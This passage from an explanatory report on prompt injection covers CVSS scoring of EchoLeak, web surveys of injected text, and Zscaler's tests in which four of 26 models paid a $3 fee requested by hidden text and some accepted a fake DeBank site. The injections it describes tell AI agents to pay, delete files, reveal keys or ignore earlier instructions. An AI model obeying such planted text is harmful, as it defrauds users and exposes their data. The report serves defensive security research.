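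Vendors usually attach a severity score from 0 to 10 when they publish a flaw. The most common scoring method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams. Vendors normally publish the base score, which describes the flaw itself and is based on the reasonable worst case across customers.

Three parts of the base score in version 3.1 concern prerequisites.

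- Privileges required is the access an attacker must already have. It is None for someone with no authorisation, Low for an ordinary user's access and High for something like an administrator's.
- User interaction is Required if a person other than the attacker must take part, and None otherwise.
- Attack complexity covers conditions beyond the attacker's control, apart from user interaction. It is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success first takes some measurable preparation against the target.

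A fourth part, the attack vector, describes how remote the attacker can be. The remaining parts describe the damage.

#### EchoLeak's score

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a base score of 9.3, which counts as critical. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the ratings behind it. The attack works over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. CVSS assigns a number to each rating and multiplies them:

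Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The four factors after 8.22 stand for the attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction, in that order. Each has its highest possible value, so 3.887 is the maximum.

Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as high (0.56), the loss of integrity as low (0.22) and the loss of availability as none (0). It also rated the scope as changed, which means that a flaw in one component harms something outside that component's control. The impact is then

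I = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (I − 0.029) − 3.25 × (I − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

When the scope changes, CVSS adds the two results and multiplies by 1.08. That gives 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw lower, at 7.5. It rated the prerequisites exactly as Microsoft did. Its score is lower only because it rated the scope as unchanged and recorded no loss of integrity, which made the damage less severe.

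The prerequisites are also open to dispute. FIRST defines user interaction to include a "user-initiated process", and EchoLeak does nothing until an employee asks Copilot a question, so on a literal reading the user interaction rating should be Required. Microsoft's choice is still defensible, because the employee does nothing unusual and will probably ask a suitable question eventually. A scorer could also rate the attack complexity as High, because the attacker can't control whether Copilot retrieves the planted text. The table recalculates the score for each choice, with Microsoft's other ratings unchanged.

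| Ratings for EchoLeak | Base score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| As Microsoft published them | 9.3 | Critical |
| User interaction required | 8.2 | High |
| High attack complexity | 7.5 | High |
| Both | 6.9 | Medium |

The same attack rates as critical or medium depending on whether an ordinary question counts as user interaction and whether retrieval counts as complexity.

#### What "no privileges required" leaves out

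The privileges rating roughly matches the first of the five conditions, the ability to write. A rating of None is clearly right for EchoLeak. The rating doesn't cover whether a filter accepts the email or whether Copilot retrieves it, and FIRST never intended it to.

The complexity rating only partly accounts for filters. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If one wording reliably gets past a classifier that every customer has, the classifier doesn't raise the complexity, even if finding that wording took months. This is reasonable for a vendor deciding how urgently to fix a flaw, since anyone can reuse the wording once it is known. A filter that one company has added belongs in a separate environmental score, which customers have to calculate themselves.

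FIRST also tells scorers to assume any configuration the attack needs. ForcedLeak therefore counts as fully exploitable, even though it can't affect a company without the enquiry form. A company assessing its own risk should check for the form before it looks at the score.

None of these ratings is a probability either. Changing user interaction from None to Required lowers the exploitability figure by 27%, whether users make the necessary request every day or once a year. By comparison, a 5% chance of retrieval made success twenty times less likely in the invented inbox example at the start.

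Two flaws with the same ratings can also require different things of an attacker. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw with the same ratings as EchoLeak. The ratings show that neither attacker needed privileges, but not whether the text arrived in an email, a shared file or a web page.

CVSS version 4.0 divides required interaction into passive and active, and Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* describes passive interactions as typically involuntary. The ordinary question in EchoLeak would fit better under passive than under None. Version 4.0 also adds a rating called attack requirements, which, as Sysdig explains, covers conditions in how the vulnerable system is deployed and run. The complexity rating then covers the work of overcoming defences. Web-to-Lead is an example of a deployment condition, because the attack needs a feature that some customers don't use. Retrieval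 might count too, but a scorer could record only that the condition exists, not how often it holds.

### Why the cases give no success rate

Researchers rarely publish their failed attempts to break a product. Suppose 50 teams each try 20 attacks, and one attack in 500 works. Readers would probably see about two disclosures and none of the 998 failures. Two disclosures could also come from 10 attempts with a success rate of one in five, so readers can't work out the success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

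Unusually, Salt Labs describes attempts that the product caught, though TechRadar's account doesn't include a count. Aim gives no count for EchoLeak either, so readers can't tell from its report whether the final email worked nearly every time or occasionally.

The researchers who reported these attacks, like LivePI's testers, often controlled both the attack and the victim's setup. Invariant Labs created the repositories and wrote the request that sent its agent to the malicious issue. Slack's reply to PromptArmor mentions a channel called "slackaitesting2", which suggests a workspace with little of the competing text found in a large company's. Aim, PromptArmor and Invariant Labs also advertise their own security products in their reports, which gives them a reason to choose dramatic examples.

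Public disclosures can omit successful attacks as well as failed ones. Criminals don't publish their methods, and victims may not notice an attack. The EchoLeak email could stop Copilot from citing it as a source, and the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and was well placed to look for earlier attacks, so its statement that no customers were affected is some evidence that none were. Nobody can check all the agents that developers connect to GitHub in the same way.

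Some flaws may also never become public because the finder has nowhere to report them. An earlier researcher found that an injection could make Manus reveal the address and password of its development server. According to Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, the researcher reported the flaw on 1 June 2025 through the ordinary support address, the only channel they could find. By the time of the Salt Labs finding, researchers could use Meta's bug bounty programme. If more people now report flaws in Manus, the number of disclosures could rise even as the product becomes harder to attack.

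## Surveys of injected text on the public web

Security researchers who disclose an attack have usually planted the text themselves. To see what other people plant, several teams have searched public web pages for instructions addressed to AI systems. They can count these instructions and often work out who had the access to write them, which gives some evidence of how hard it is to place text on real websites.

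### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

The most detailed counts come from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as different ways of telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. The same phrases turn up in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches, judging similar ones as a group where they could. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

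That is about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one such page roughly every three and a half years. Agents don't choose pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, so this is only a rough indication of how rare such text is on an ordinary page.

### Who wrote the injections

| Who wrote the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
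|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 (63%) |
| Contributors, such as people posting jobs | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 (9%) |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 (28%) |

Site operators wrote 44 times as many of the injections as users did. The difficulty of posting on other people's sites may explain the gap, since operators need nobody's permission to write on their own sites, while a commenter may need an account and has to get past the moderators. The survey can't separate this from other possible causes.

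#### One decision, many pages

An operator can add a line to a site's page design once and have it appear on every page, so some decisions are counted hundreds of times in the 80.6%. Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought their total to 15,387 injections. Five of the ten most common wordings in that larger set appeared on only one or two hosts each but accounted for 4,274 injections, or 28% of the total.

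Counting hosts instead of injections raises the users' share from 1.8% to 28%. Counting hosts can undercount contributors, though, because thousands of unrelated people may post on one job site. Khodayari and colleagues suggest counting hosts for operators and pages for contributors. By that count, operators planted text on 179 hosts and contributors planted it on 2,058 pages. Contributors would then be the largest group by far, unless a few of them posted hundreds of pages each.

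More than half of the operators' injections (5,408) were in response headers, where visitors can't write. Excluding those, operators wrote 65% of the injections, contributors 32% and users 3%.

#### Different motives

Operators also have reasons for planting text that don't apply to commenters. The table shows the purposes of the injections in the larger set. Some injections had more than one.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
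|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The injections usually targeted programs that copy websites' content. Website owners may well want to spoil the output of such programs, but people who comment on someone else's site have little to protect. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to steal data, so the survey includes few people with the aims that researchers give their simulated attackers.

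Job advertisements suggest that motive can matter more than the difficulty of posting. Posting one normally requires an employer's account and sometimes a fee, which is more than most sites require of commenters. Yet contributors wrote nearly ten times as many injections as users did. One likely reason is that some employers want to catch applicants who let an AI fill in the form.

#### Removal before the crawl

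A crawler records only what is online when it visits, so it is more likely to find text that stays up for a long time. If people post r injections a day and each stays up for L days, about r × L are online at any moment. Operators and users could therefore have posted at the same rate despite the 44-to-1 ratio, if operators' text stayed up for a year on average and users' text for about eight days. Removing users' text after eight days would do little to protect an agent that reads the forum every day.

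Much of the injected text in the survey had been online for months. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages, where these existed, and found injections in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. They don't break these figures down by author, but site operators wrote most of the injections, so the figures mainly describe text that operators placed. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which may moderate more strictly or have owners with less reason to plant such text.

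Friction may explain some of the difference between operators and users, but the survey's 80.6% figure does not measure how much. To measure the effect of moderation, researchers would need a forum's records of the comments it rejected or deleted.

### Pranks, protests and fraud

Google published a scan of the same archive in April 2026. The company searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on the page, and had people review the results. Most of what it found was harmless or self-interested: pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading.

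A few injections were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individual site authors who were experimenting or joking. It saw little sign of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google reads this as growing interest among attackers, which may be right, but it doesn't give the number of cases. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, which is much less likely for an increase from 2,500 to 3,300. Even a large increase could come from one operator who added a line to every page of a big site, so a count of hosts would be more informative.

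The older copies of pages that Khodayari and colleagues examined can't confirm the trend, because the researchers started from pages that had injections in October 2025. That leaves out any page whose owner had removed an injection before then.

#### Ten sites from Forcepoint

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes live sites that Forcepoint found with a similar phrase search. One page contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another directs agents to a donation link. Others contain instructions to reveal a secret key or delete files. Sewani gives no example of an agent that followed any of these instructions.

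He calls the writers of these texts attackers throughout, but the site owners appear to have written several of them. One is an instruction for AI summaries to credit the site's author and recommend his services. Another directs readers to the site it already appears on, and in a third, the writer claims that the copyright owner forbids an answer. Nine of the ten texts are in hidden elements, code comments or metadata, where an ordinary commenter usually can't write. Whoever put them there had probably built the page or broken into the site, so these cases are weak evidence of what an outsider can post.

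Sewani also takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found heavy reuse too, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases. But they point out that their data doesn't show coordination. Site owners who copy a joke or a warning from one another would produce the same pattern.

#### An advertisement for an AI reviewer

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a clearer case of fraud. A page selling "military glasses" had a fake discount, invented customer comments and hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The researchers counted 24 separate injection attempts on the page.

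If an advertising platform uses an AI system to check the pages that advertisers submit, an attacker who submits a page can get it read more easily than most web page owners can, because the platform directs the system to it. The attacker needs whatever account and payment details the platform requires. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker.

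Unit 42 grades the injections it finds by the attacker's intent because it has little information on which ones work. Text that tells any AI reader to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with database access ever opens the page. The grades don't account for what the attacker needs, so they measure probability even less well than CVSS scores do.

### Search rankings and attacker-owned pages

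Most people who own a malicious page have to attract agents to it. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes two campaigns that tried to do this by manipulating search rankings.

#### A fake software package

In one campaign, the attacker published documentation for a fake Python package. The attacker filled the page's code with keywords about installing packages and fixing errors so that search engines would match it to questions on those subjects. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker told agents to buy a $3 developer licence to clear an error. Human developers saw the same payment options on the page.

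Zscaler shows the site at the top of the search results for the package's name. That position is fairly easy to reach because the name is invented and has little competition, as was true of the invented product measure that Luo and colleagues tested.

Something still has to make an agent search for the invented name. The attacker may have used GitHub for this, where one account had ten repositories linked to similar sites. A developer who found one of these repositories might ask an agent to set it up, and the agent would then look for the documentation. According to SC Media, the other sites also contained requests for small payments, such as to resolve a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

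The campaign needed only websites and a free GitHub account, not access to any victim's systems. Assuming a domain costs $12 a year, four $3 payments would cover it. These requirements might discourage a prankster, but not someone who expects even a few agents to pay.

#### Did any agent pay?

Zscaler built its own agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and tested the page on 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four of them made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

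Four of the 26 models (15%) paid, but this doesn't show how likely an agent is to pay. Zscaler doesn't report how often it ran each model, so a model that paid once would count the same as one that paid on every visit. The four are also older models, and users of newer ones may face less risk. The test agent could pay without asking anyone, which many real agents can't do.

Outside this test, there is no evidence that an agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report doesn't support that claim.

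#### A copy of a cryptocurrency site

In the other campaign, the attacker registered a domain resembling that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The page used keywords such as the service's name and "login", and hidden text told AI systems to treat it as the official site. Zscaler describes these attempts to rank highly but doesn't report the position the page reached.

This attacker had to compete with a real, well-known site, which seems to have helped the models. Zscaler asked each of the 26 models which addresses were trustworthy sources for DeBank. None accepted the fake when the official site was among the pages provided. Only GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared with other pages but not the official one, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Zscaler's summary figure of two models out of 26 combines these last two cases.

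A normal search for DeBank would probably return the official site as well, and no model was fooled when both sites were present. The fake would be more dangerous to an agent that reached it through a link and checked nothing else.

### What the surveys miss

Web surveys leave out most of the places where an outsider's text is likely to affect an agent. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. It also contains no private inboxes, calendars, workplace chats or customer databases. Of the six disclosed attacks compared earlier, only the one that used a public GitHub issue put its text on a page that a crawler could have saved.

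A survey can miss injected text on a public site if the operator shows it only to visitors that look like AI agents and the survey's crawler receives a harmless page. Other planted text never appears on a page. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports finding text in scripts on the company's own platform that was meant to influence its AI-based detection system. A survey of web pages would probably not include those scripts.

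The choice of search phrases also limits the results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found directly told the model to abandon its task, but they searched largely for phrases that do this, so the figure partly reflects their method. They acknowledge that they may have missed subtler, disguised or non-English wording, and they didn't search images. A phrase search would also miss a false refund amount or the name of a malicious package, because neither contains an instruction. If skilled attackers prefer such methods, the surveys will make attacks on the web look cruder than they are.

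#### Text on a page and text in a context

A survey can show that somebody wrote an injection and that it stayed online long enough for a crawler to save it, but not that an agent opened the page. Even if an agent did open it, the model may not have received the injected text, because converting the page for the model may have removed it.

Some site operators may already have part of the missing evidence. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 hosts that worked as traps, for instance by telling an AI visitor to request a particular address. Each request to that address is a sign that a system read the text and obeyed it. If no request arrives, the agent may have ignored the text or never received it. Operators who also recorded which visitors identified themselves as AI agents could estimate what share of the agents that opened the page obeyed the text.
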